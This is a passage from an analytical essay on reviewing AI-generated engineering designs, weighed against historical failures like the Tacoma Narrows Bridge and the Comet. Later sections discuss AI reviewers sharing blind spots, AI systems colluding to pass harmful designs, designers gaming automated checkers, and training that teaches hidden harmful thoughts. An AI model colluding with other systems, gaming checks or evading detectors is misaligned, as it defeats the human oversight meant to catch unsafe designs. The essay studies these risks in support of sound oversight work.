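They also report that the cost per kilowatt is 8.1 per cent lower, at 18,197 yuan instead of 19,800. Multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel weights gives exactly 18,197, so they probably calculated the cost saving from the steel saving. If the cost covers the turbine and moorings as well as the foundation, this method overstates the saving, because using less steel in the hull would not make the turbine cheaper.

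TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper. They knew the human design well and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But the AI system benefited from their project, which supplied site information and was one of the designs used to calibrate the system's scoring. Some of the steel saving may also disappear later, because the system has not designed the details a shipyard needs to build the foundation.

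### Three rounds of questions

The China Classification Society (CCS) gave the foundation Approval in Principle, a classification society's finding, made before detailed design, that a concept meets its rules. The authors say they submitted drawings and calculations covering stability, strength, motion in waves and moorings, and that a CCS panel raised three rounds of questions. The first round covered the reasons for the design and its stability, the second covered strength and fatigue under combined loads, and the third covered the moorings, extreme conditions and the way loads travel through the structure.

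The authors replied with further analysis and changed the design before CCS issued its certificate. CCS's review seems to have been more thorough than the one the Tacoma bridge received in August 1938, when the three reviewers had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses. But the changes make it harder to credit the approval to the AI system alone.

According to the paper, detailed design, inspection during construction and final approval must still follow this approval, and people remain responsible for detailed design and construction. The simulations cannot fully represent breaking waves, waves slamming into the hull, or complex failures when wind and waves come from different directions. Studying these would require tests in a wave basin or an extremely large amount of computation. The paper also acknowledges that only a full-scale prototype could support a claim that the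 platform would survive a typhoon.

The system does not yet plan the welds or their inspection, so a review at the concept stage cannot examine them. Many of the fractures in the wartime ships started at welds.

### The automated reviewer

Sending every candidate design to a classification society would be far too expensive, so the system includes a program called the Automated Reviewer. It gives each candidate five scores from 0 to 100 and combines them:

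*S* = 0.15*c* + 0.30*s* + 0.25*u* + 0.15*b* + 0.15*f*

The scores are for power capacity (*c*), steel per megawatt (*s*), unit cost (*u*), ease of construction (*b*) and fatigue life (*f*). The search can stop when a candidate meets the engineering limits and reaches 85 overall, with no score below 60. The foundation sent to CCS scored 91.

The program rates numbers from the earlier steps on scales based on 11 real floating wind projects of 2 to 20 MW, and runs no simulations of its own. The score mainly measures how competitive a design is. More than half of the total depends on steel and cost, and fatigue life is the only criterion that directly concerns a failure mechanism. A design with the minimum 60 for fatigue and 100 for everything else would score 94, more than the design that CCS approved. However, the sizing step has already rejected designs whose calculated strength or fatigue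 life is too low.

Yu and colleagues call the threshold of 85 "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". They set it at the 90th percentile of the reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so roughly nine in ten approved projects would fall below it. The threshold therefore cannot separate designs that regulators accept from designs they reject.

They tested the threshold of 85 by submitting one design, which CCS approved. At the 95 per cent level, one approval is consistent with any approval rate above 5 per cent for designs scoring above 85, because the chance that a randomly chosen design passes equals the approval rate. Nobody submitted a low-scoring design to see whether CCS would reject it, and the approved design had changed since the program scored it.

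The other evidence is a comparison with published rules. The authors scored the same reference projects a second time, against a classification society's standards for loads, stability and the simulation of floating turbines. They found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores. If *d* is the difference between a project's two ranks and there are *n* projects without ties, the rank correlation is

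1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if both methods put the projects in the same order, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. With 11 projects, a value of 0.717 means that a project's two ranks typically differ by about two places. Because there are so few projects, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

People designed these 11 projects without trying to score well on this formula. An AI system that searches thousands of candidates for a high score is more likely to find designs the formula rates too highly, so the agreement may be weaker for the designs the program is meant to judge.

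### Agreement is not accuracy

A perfect correlation would still show only that the two methods rank designs in the same order. Suppose a design's true merit is *T*. Both methods make the same error *E*, perhaps because neither considers a certain failure mechanism, and each also makes an error of its own, *a* or *r*. The two scores are

*A* = *T* + *E* + *a*

*R* = *T* + *E* + *r*

The difference between them is *a* − *r*. The shared error has cancelled out, so no comparison of the scores can reveal it.

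An error shared by two review methods can make their scores agree more while making them less accurate, so someone who saw only the scores would think the reviewing had improved. Suppose the designs' true merit has a variance of 1, and each method's own error has a variance of 0.5. Without a shared error, the correlation between the two scores is 0.67, and each score's correlation with true merit is 0.82. Adding an independent shared error with a variance of 1 raises the correlation between the scores to 0.80 and lowers their correlation with true merit to 0.63.

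Moisseiff's calculations for the Tacoma bridge, his three reviewers' conclusions and the model tests at Berkeley were also consistent about steady loads, but none of them covered flutter. To find out whether the Automated Reviewer is accurate, researchers would have to compare its scores with something other than a reviewer's opinion, such as tests in a wave basin or damage to platforms at sea.

### What other systems check

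In mechanical engineering, researchers have begun to add physical checks to AI systems that write computer-aided design (CAD) models. Earlier systems mostly judged a part by its shape. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents design an aluminium part for a given set of supports, forces and space limits. A separate program calculated the stresses, and the agents used the results to revise the part up to ten times. The agents could not alter the results.

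The agents' target was a safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the stress at which the metal stretches permanently divided by the highest stress in the part. The agents reached the target in 49 of 83 runs (59 per cent) when they had the stress results, and in 6 of 27 (22 per cent) when they could judge the part only by its appearance. Most of the parts that missed the target were stronger than they needed to be.

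These checks can detect a part that would bend permanently under a steady load, has disconnected pieces or does not fit the space. Berger and colleagues leave vibration and heat to future work, and the stress check does not account for how often a load repeats. A part with a safety factor of 2 could therefore fail by fatigue. The Comet's cabin failed this way, although a test section had survived twice its working pressure.

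Older topology optimisation software can solve the same problem. It took an average of 18.6 seconds to finish a part, while a single round of the agents' work took 28.7 seconds. But the agents produced a CAD model that an engineer could edit, instead of a rough shape that the engineer would have to trace.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ENGDESIGN, a broader benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and chips. A script tests each design, often by simulation, and the design passes if it meets every requirement. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, passed 34 per cent of the time. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60 per cent after ten rounds in which it saw its previous results. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

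The improvement with feedback is more relevant to design review because it suggests that a model can learn to satisfy a check by seeing where its design failed. That makes it more important for the check to cover the right things. ENGDESIGN's scripts can detect any breach of a requirement that the task's author wrote down. Each task comes with a working solution, so somebody already knew what a good design had to do. Reviewers of a novel bridge or aircraft may not know all the requirements.

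Process plants, such as chemical works, pose a different problem because their designs are spread over many drawings, lists and computer models. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) proposes storing all of this as linked files that AI agents can edit and software can test. The article argues for this approach but does not demonstrate a complete system. Demeyer founded a company that develops software of this kind.

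The proposed tests can find a valve that appears on a drawing but is missing from the 3D model, a flow that does not balance, or equipment placed too close together. They would also catch side effects, such as a pump or control valve that is now the wrong size because moving a pipe changed the pressure lost along it. Under the proposal, each change would list which checks ran and which did not. Such a record would have helped the reviewers of several designs in earlier sections.

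Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect checking to limit the pace of this work, because AI agents can propose changes faster than anyone can verify them. They would let agents review qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as how easy a piping layout will be to maintain. But they warn that a reviewing agent built on the same model as the designing agent is not truly independent, and they want an engineer to authorise every change. They also point out that a mistake in a shared template or test could spread to many plants.

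Chip designers have some of the strongest checks. Software can prove that a circuit meets its specification, and other programs test whether signals arrive on time and whether a factory can make the layout. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, New York University and Stanford University, recommends using these checks to guide AI agents. The checks can detect a circuit that departs from its specification but cannot detect an error in the specification itself. The paper also reports many cases in which AI wrote both a design and its tests, against the usual practice of keeping the two jobs separate. A misunderstanding could then affect both the design and the tests.

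AI-generated circuit designs could also be harder for people to review. If an agent is rewarded only for circuits that work and are fast, small and efficient, nothing makes it follow conventions that people recognise. It might produce a correct design that "follows no recognizable pattern". Reviewers normally trace the reasons for a design and compare it with circuits they know, and both would become much harder. The paper presents this as a concern and does not describe an actual chip with the problem. But comparison with familiar designs is valuable evidence, and it led Condron to doubt the narrow Tacoma bridge.

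### AI-generated designs in service

None of these studies reports an AI-generated structure, vehicle or machine with a service record, though some may exist, particularly among parts shaped by older optimisation software. The approval of the floating foundation, the tests of CAD parts and the benchmark scores are all evidence about designs before use.

In a chapter of *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026), Faez Ahmed, Wei Chen and Mark Fuge ask why aerospace companies do not yet use AI to design and certify entire drones. They blame scattered and secret data, models that become unreliable outside their training conditions (for example, when an aircraft encounters flutter), and the difficulty of checking the results. They think that, for most applications, physical checks alone may not be enough and checking by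 people is difficult.

Aviation regulators need a chain of evidence that they can audit, and it is unclear who should sign for a design if nobody can follow the reasoning of the system that produced it. Yu and colleagues propose that the engineer who submits an AI-generated design should remain accountable for it. Ahmed, Chen and Fuge expect small changes to existing designs to be easier to certify, which would discourage more radical uses of AI. If so, the first AI-generated designs to enter service may be small variations on familiar ones, and their record would be weak evidence about novel designs.

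Floating wind turbines designed by people also have a short service record. If all 11 reference projects had operated for five years without a serious failure, their combined 55 years of service would exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 18 per year, by the 3/*n* rule.

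## What the historical failures imply for reviewing AI-generated designs

AI-generated designs have almost no service record, so for now people have to rely on reviewing them. That works only if judging a design is easier than producing one. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about whether judging work is easier than producing it, because many of them hope to hand difficult research to AI and check the results.

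### Whether judging is easier than doing

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave little argument for this and said his own plans did not depend on it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed the same principle among his reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

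In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that people will struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large program written by an AI system, but if a second system points to a suspected bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real. Wei makes a similar point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*: engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick. Anyone can check a website by using it, and a fault rarely hurts anybody. Checking a bridge that way is more dangerous, because it means letting traffic onto the bridge, where a fault could hurt people.

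John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he wrote that most things in his house have faults he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem in work that people delegate to AI.

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell from a powerful AI system's output what its effects will be, because the output acts on a world they only partly understand. People in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for an air conditioner would not see why the air came out cold.

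The reviewers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were in a milder version of that position. They had the drawings, but their theory of suspension bridges left out how wind could twist the deck. A test can reveal an effect that nobody understands, as the wind tunnel did for the Tacoma deck. People in the thirteenth century could likewise have switched on an air conditioner and felt the cold air. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for plans that nobody can try out safely than for a structure that engineers can test.

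Two other alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Mark Xu, replied that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One of them pointed out that the claim is only a comparison, so hidden faults in a refrigerator count against it only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults. Wentworth answered that a single property can prevent safe delegation if people's lives depend on it and they cannot check it. Christiano did not join the discussion.

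Both sides can be right about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Checking Moisseiff's stresses would have been much easier than designing the bridge, but it would not have prevented flutter. Wentworth's standard is more useful for design review, because a bridge has to survive every failure mechanism it meets. However, reviewers can also refuse a design they find too hard to judge. In 1938 they could have asked for Eldridge's more expensive version, which was more like existing bridges.

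In Leike's example, somebody has already pointed out the flaw. Engineers have been good at confirming such flaws, and the Comet and Tacoma investigators each did so within a few months. The generator–verifier gap is real in these cases, but it helps only once someone suspects the right mechanism. Before the accidents, more reviewers with the same training would mostly have missed the same flaws.

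### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer might think more or less independently than Moisseiff's colleagues did. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured to what extent language models make the same mistakes and whether this affects how they grade one another.

Simply counting agreements would be misleading. If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

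*k* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance. *k* is 0 when the models' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

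In one study, nine AI models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges did not see the correct answers, so they had to rely on their own knowledge, as a reviewer of a novel design does. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

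One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, individual AI reviewers will improve, but adding a second AI reviewer will help less.

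A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If two reviewers each miss a fraction *q* of design flaws, and the error consistency between them is *k*, the fraction that both miss is

*q*² + *kq*(1 − *q*)

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of flaws and their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent of flaws get past both. If the correlation between their errors, *k*, is 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent. Adding more reviewers may help very little. Suppose that all reviewers miss the same 5.3 per cent of flaws and that each also misses a random 5 per cent of the rest. One reviewer then misses about 10 per cent of flaws and two together miss about 5.5 per cent, but a hundred would still miss 5.3 per cent.

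These miss rates are only illustrative. Goel and colleagues studied exam questions rather than engineering designs, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The researchers also did not show that similarity causes the generous grading. That would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

In their other, more encouraging experiment, they trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 kinds of task. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had been making different mistakes. The smaller model correctly answered some questions that the larger one got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger one got 42 per cent of these right. A reviewer can therefore be less capable than the designer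 and still be useful, if it knows different things. In 1938 an electrical engineer who had seen power lines gallop in the wind might have been more useful in reviewing a suspension bridge design than another expert on suspension bridges.

### Whether debate would find a missing mechanism

Some researchers hope that AI systems can expose each other's mistakes in debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a third system decides which argument is better. Goel and colleagues consider debate a more promising form of oversight than simple grading, but their measure works only on short answers, so they could not use it to assess debate.

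Debate should help if one side knows how the design could fail. For example, a system arguing against the Electra's approval could have cited the 1938 paper on propeller whirl and raised the question of what would happen if an engine mount broke. The judge would then have needed only to recognize that the problem deserved a wind tunnel test, not to discover it.

If neither side knows the failure mechanism, debate may make the design look safer than it is. The Tacoma reviews included something close to a debate, and Condron lost it although he was right. He had only a doubt to set against an established theory, so a judge who rewarded the better argument would probably have sided with his opponents.

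Debate could still work if the judge rewarded debaters for proposing useful tests as well as for winning arguments. A debater who had never heard of flutter could have pointed out that nobody had measured the wind's force on a moving deck of this shape. For the Comet, a debater could have noted that de Havilland had stretched its test cabin at twice the working pressure, something no aircraft in service had experienced. Differences like this are often in the test records, and an AI system could list hundreds of them with little effort. Someone would then have to decide which ones matter, and the list could never be complete.

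In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky doubts that people can rely on AI systems to check each other at all. He imagines one system designing tiny machines and another, with different goals, checking the designs. If both were advanced enough to understand each other's code, they could secretly agree to let a harmful design through and share the benefits. Such collusion would require far more of the systems than ordinary debate does. Even without collusion, a shared gap in knowledge is enough to make both sides of a debate overlook a flaw.

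### What a well-read reviewer could have known

The best argument for AI reviewers is that several of the mechanisms behind past failures were in print before those failures happened. Power lines had galloped in the wind, a welded bridge at Hasselt had snapped, and Japanese researchers had described people walking in time with a swaying footbridge. No engineer can read the literature of every field, but a language model trained on much of it might connect a new design to a known mechanism without being told which field to look in.

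This would be an improvement on the reviews of the past, but a reviewer who knows a fact may not raise it at the right moment. If a reviewer lists 50 possible mechanisms and the engineers can test only five, the right one has to be in the top five. A random order would put it there only 10 per cent of the time. Knowledge from another field can also mislead, as the theory of flutter in wings might have done at Tacoma.

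Some important evidence is never published. Boeing had a simulator result for the 737 MAX, and the owners of the MOL Comfort had maintenance records that showed buckled plates. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in chip design, where confidentiality agreements keep much of the best data out of AI training. They add that engineers keep other knowledge only in their heads, including the reasons for some exceptions to the usual rules. An AI reviewer would need access to company records, and it would still lack the knowledge that nobody had written down.

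### A test without hindsight

Asking a current model to review the Tacoma drawings would prove little, because its training data includes many accounts of the collapse. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text written before the design was approved. The model would receive the documents the original reviewers had, rank the ways the structure might fail, and propose a test for each.

The people running the test could still give the answer away. If they ask whether wind could twist the deck, they have already done the difficult part. They should give the same general instructions for every design and include many designs that worked. The people who score the lists shouldn't know which designs failed.

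A structure can survive despite a flawed design. The Golden Gate Bridge is still standing, although a model of it was unstable in a wind tunnel. Later tests and repairs should therefore count as evidence about a design, along with collapses.

The oldest cases would be the hardest to use. There is much less text from before 1938 than from before 2000, so a model trained on it might miss flutter because it was a poor model. The Millennium Bridge and the 787 battery would give clearer results. Eight failures is also a very small sample. If the model ranked the right mechanism in its top five in all eight cases, its true success rate could still be as low as 69 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Four successes out of eight would be consistent with anything from 16 to 84 per cent.

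Another approach is to have AI reviewers record their concerns about new designs before wave-basin tests, fatigue tests or the first years of service. The outcomes could not be in any model's training data, and each test would add a case. Collecting enough failures would take years, but the wave-basin and fatigue tests would give some results sooner.

### How optimisation can remove hidden protection

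AI-generated designs may also be harder to review than older ones, partly because an optimiser can remove unintended protection more thoroughly. It cuts any steel that its listed limits do not require.

Human designers have done this too. Bending stiffness grows roughly with the square of the depth if the amount of steel along the top and bottom edges stays the same. Moisseiff's change from 25-foot trusses to 8-foot girders would therefore have reduced the stiffness about tenfold.

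Software can compare many more designs than Moisseiff could. Suppose that among designs that pass every check, the lighter ones tend to have less protection against a failure mechanism the checks don't cover, with a correlation of 0.5 between weight and protection. If weight and protection both follow a bell curve, and designs fail when their protection is more than two standard deviations below average, about 2 per cent of these designs would fail. If an engineer picks the lightest of ten, the chance of failure rises to about 9 per cent. If a program picks the lightest of a thousand, it rises to about 33 per cent.

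The result depends heavily on how strongly extra weight correlates with the hidden protection. If the two are unrelated, choosing the lightest design adds no risk of this kind. But they were probably related in several of the historical cases, because deeper trusses and overlapping plates both used more steel.

Reviewers can look for lost protection by comparing an optimised design with the last conventional one and asking what each missing part used to do. In chip design, Lee and colleagues recommend writing down engineers' unstated knowledge so that AI systems do not accidentally violate it. That would preserve protection whose purpose somebody remembers, but it would not have saved the riveted seams on ships, because nobody had recorded that they stopped cracks. Reviewers therefore also need tests of whatever replaces the missing part.

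### Designs that arrive faster than experience

Christiano observes that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. If a flaw takes five years to appear and engineers produce a new generation of designs every five years, they can fix it in the next generation. If AI produces a new generation every three months, twenty generations will have the same flaw before anyone sees it.

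Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect construction to become the bottleneck once design is fast, so most AI-generated designs might still be on paper, where engineers can correct them cheaply. They also warn against copying the habits of software companies too closely. A company can often withdraw a faulty program within minutes, but a factory may already have built a pressure vessel to the wrong specification.

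Fast design could also leave fewer people able to review the designs. Schweidtmann and Demeyer note that junior engineers learn much of their craft from routine checking, which AI may take over. Lee and colleagues report that some designers already cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. Bridge engineers took about half a century to forget why stiff decks mattered, and engineers who stopped doing their own calculations might lose such knowledge sooner.

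### Designs made to pass the checker

Moisseiff submitted his design to three reviewers once. An AI designer can submit thousands of variations to an automated checker and learn from each rejection. If every variation has a serious flaw and the checker wrongly passes each with probability *e*, the chance that at least one of *n* variations passes is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If its errors are independent, a checker that wrongly passes 1 per cent of flawed designs has about a 10 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten, and a 63 per cent chance of passing at least one of a hundred. Feedback could make the problem worse, because the designer can learn which kinds of flaw get through.

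Training an AI designer against a stress calculation could produce stronger parts, but it could also produce parts whose weaknesses the calculation misses, even if the designer intends no deception. Yudkowsky makes a related point in his essay for MIRI about training an AI system against a detector of harmful thoughts. The training may remove some of those thoughts, but it may also teach the system to have harmful thoughts that are harder to detect.

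Engineers can reduce this risk by never showing the designer the results of the final test and by having a different team choose the test's loads and method. If a design failed, the team that submitted it would have to find the cause before submitting another, because repeated attempts would allow designs to be optimised for the test. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would keep the test informative.

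### Five safeguards compared

The historical cases give a rough idea of which safeguards are worth using. In the table, "Yes" means a safeguard would probably have revealed the flaw before normal use, and "Doubt" means it would have given reviewers a reason to look further. "Limit" means it would have reduced the harm, or did so. For the MOL Comfort and the Bayesian, a representative test includes a calculation of the real service conditions.

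| Case | Comparison with precedent | Representative test | Independent analysis | Limited, monitored first use | Withdrawal after an unexplained failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Doubt | Yes | Doubt | Limit | No |
| Welded ships | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Limit | Limit |
| Comet | Doubt | Yes | Doubt | Limit | Limit |
| Electra | Doubt | Yes | Doubt | Limit | Limit |
| Millennium Bridge | No | Yes | No | Limit | Limit |
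| Boeing 787 battery | Doubt | Yes | Doubt | Limit | Limit |
| MOL Comfort | No | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Limit |
| Bayesian | Doubt | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These judgments are made with hindsight, which overstates the value of representative tests more than that of other methods. A "Yes" in that column means only that a suitable test existed, and engineers might not have chosen it. Some tests need less foresight than others. Repeatedly pressurising an unused Comet cabin while bending its wings reproduces much of a flight, so it can reveal flaws that nobody suspects, whereas testing an Electra with a weakened engine mount requires someone to first think that the mount might be weak.

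Physical tests are also expensive. An aircraft manufacturer can use up an airframe in testing, but a bridge owner cannot build a spare bridge, and a small model may behave differently from the real structure. Still, a test can reveal an effect that every calculation left out. If AI makes calculations much cheaper, it would make sense to spend some of the savings on tests.

Reviewers can compare a design with earlier ones to decide what to examine closely, with little downside. Rejecting every unusual design would do great harm, because that rule would also have ruled out jet airliners. Comparison with earlier designs does not help when a design seems no worse than similar ones, as with the Millennium Bridge and the MOL Comfort.

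An independent analyst could have exposed the Bayesian's weakness simply by calculating its stability with the sails down and the centreboard raised. For the Comet, an analyst would have had to measure the stress right at the edge of the windows, because repeating de Havilland's calculation would have given the same misleading average. Independent analysts should therefore start from the purpose of the design and the conditions it will face, and see the designer's calculations only after finishing their own. Using a second AI system for this analysis could make it much cheaper, but only if that system does not miss the same flaws as the one that produced the design.

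A period of limited first use can be brief when the danger appears quickly. Arup could have let people onto the Millennium Bridge in gradually larger groups before opening it, and would probably have discovered the swaying at around 160 people. If ten 787s had carried only freight, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the first battery failure would have taken about ten months on average at the rate seen in service. The Bayesian sailed for 16 years before it met the wind that sank it, so no reasonable trial period would have revealed the danger.

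Monitoring also has to lead to action. At Tacoma, engineers watched the deck move for four months, but nobody found a way to save the bridge. Closing it on the last morning probably saved lives. With the welded ships, the pattern of fractures became clear from reports of ships in service. Holding most of the fleet back until then would have deprived the Allies of cargo they badly needed.

Withdrawing a design from service after a fatal accident can prevent more deaths. Keeping the Comets grounded after the Elba crash would have saved the 21 people who died near Naples, and grounding the Electras after the Texas crash would have saved the 63 who died in Indiana. Withdrawal costs operators more the longer the cause takes to find. The Comet's tank test took less than ten weeks, though it began only after the Naples accident had made cabin fatigue a more likely cause. A strict speed limit after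 the first Electra crash might have prevented much of the danger while letting airlines keep flying the aircraft.

When an AI-generated design fails, investigators may not know which other designs to withdraw. An airline can ground every aircraft of one type, but an AI system might use the same mistaken assumption in a bridge, a crane and a pressure vessel that look nothing alike. Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose linking every item in a plant's design to the information behind it, so that engineers can find everything affected by a change. If designers kept such records across projects, investigators could trace a false assumption to every design that relied on it.
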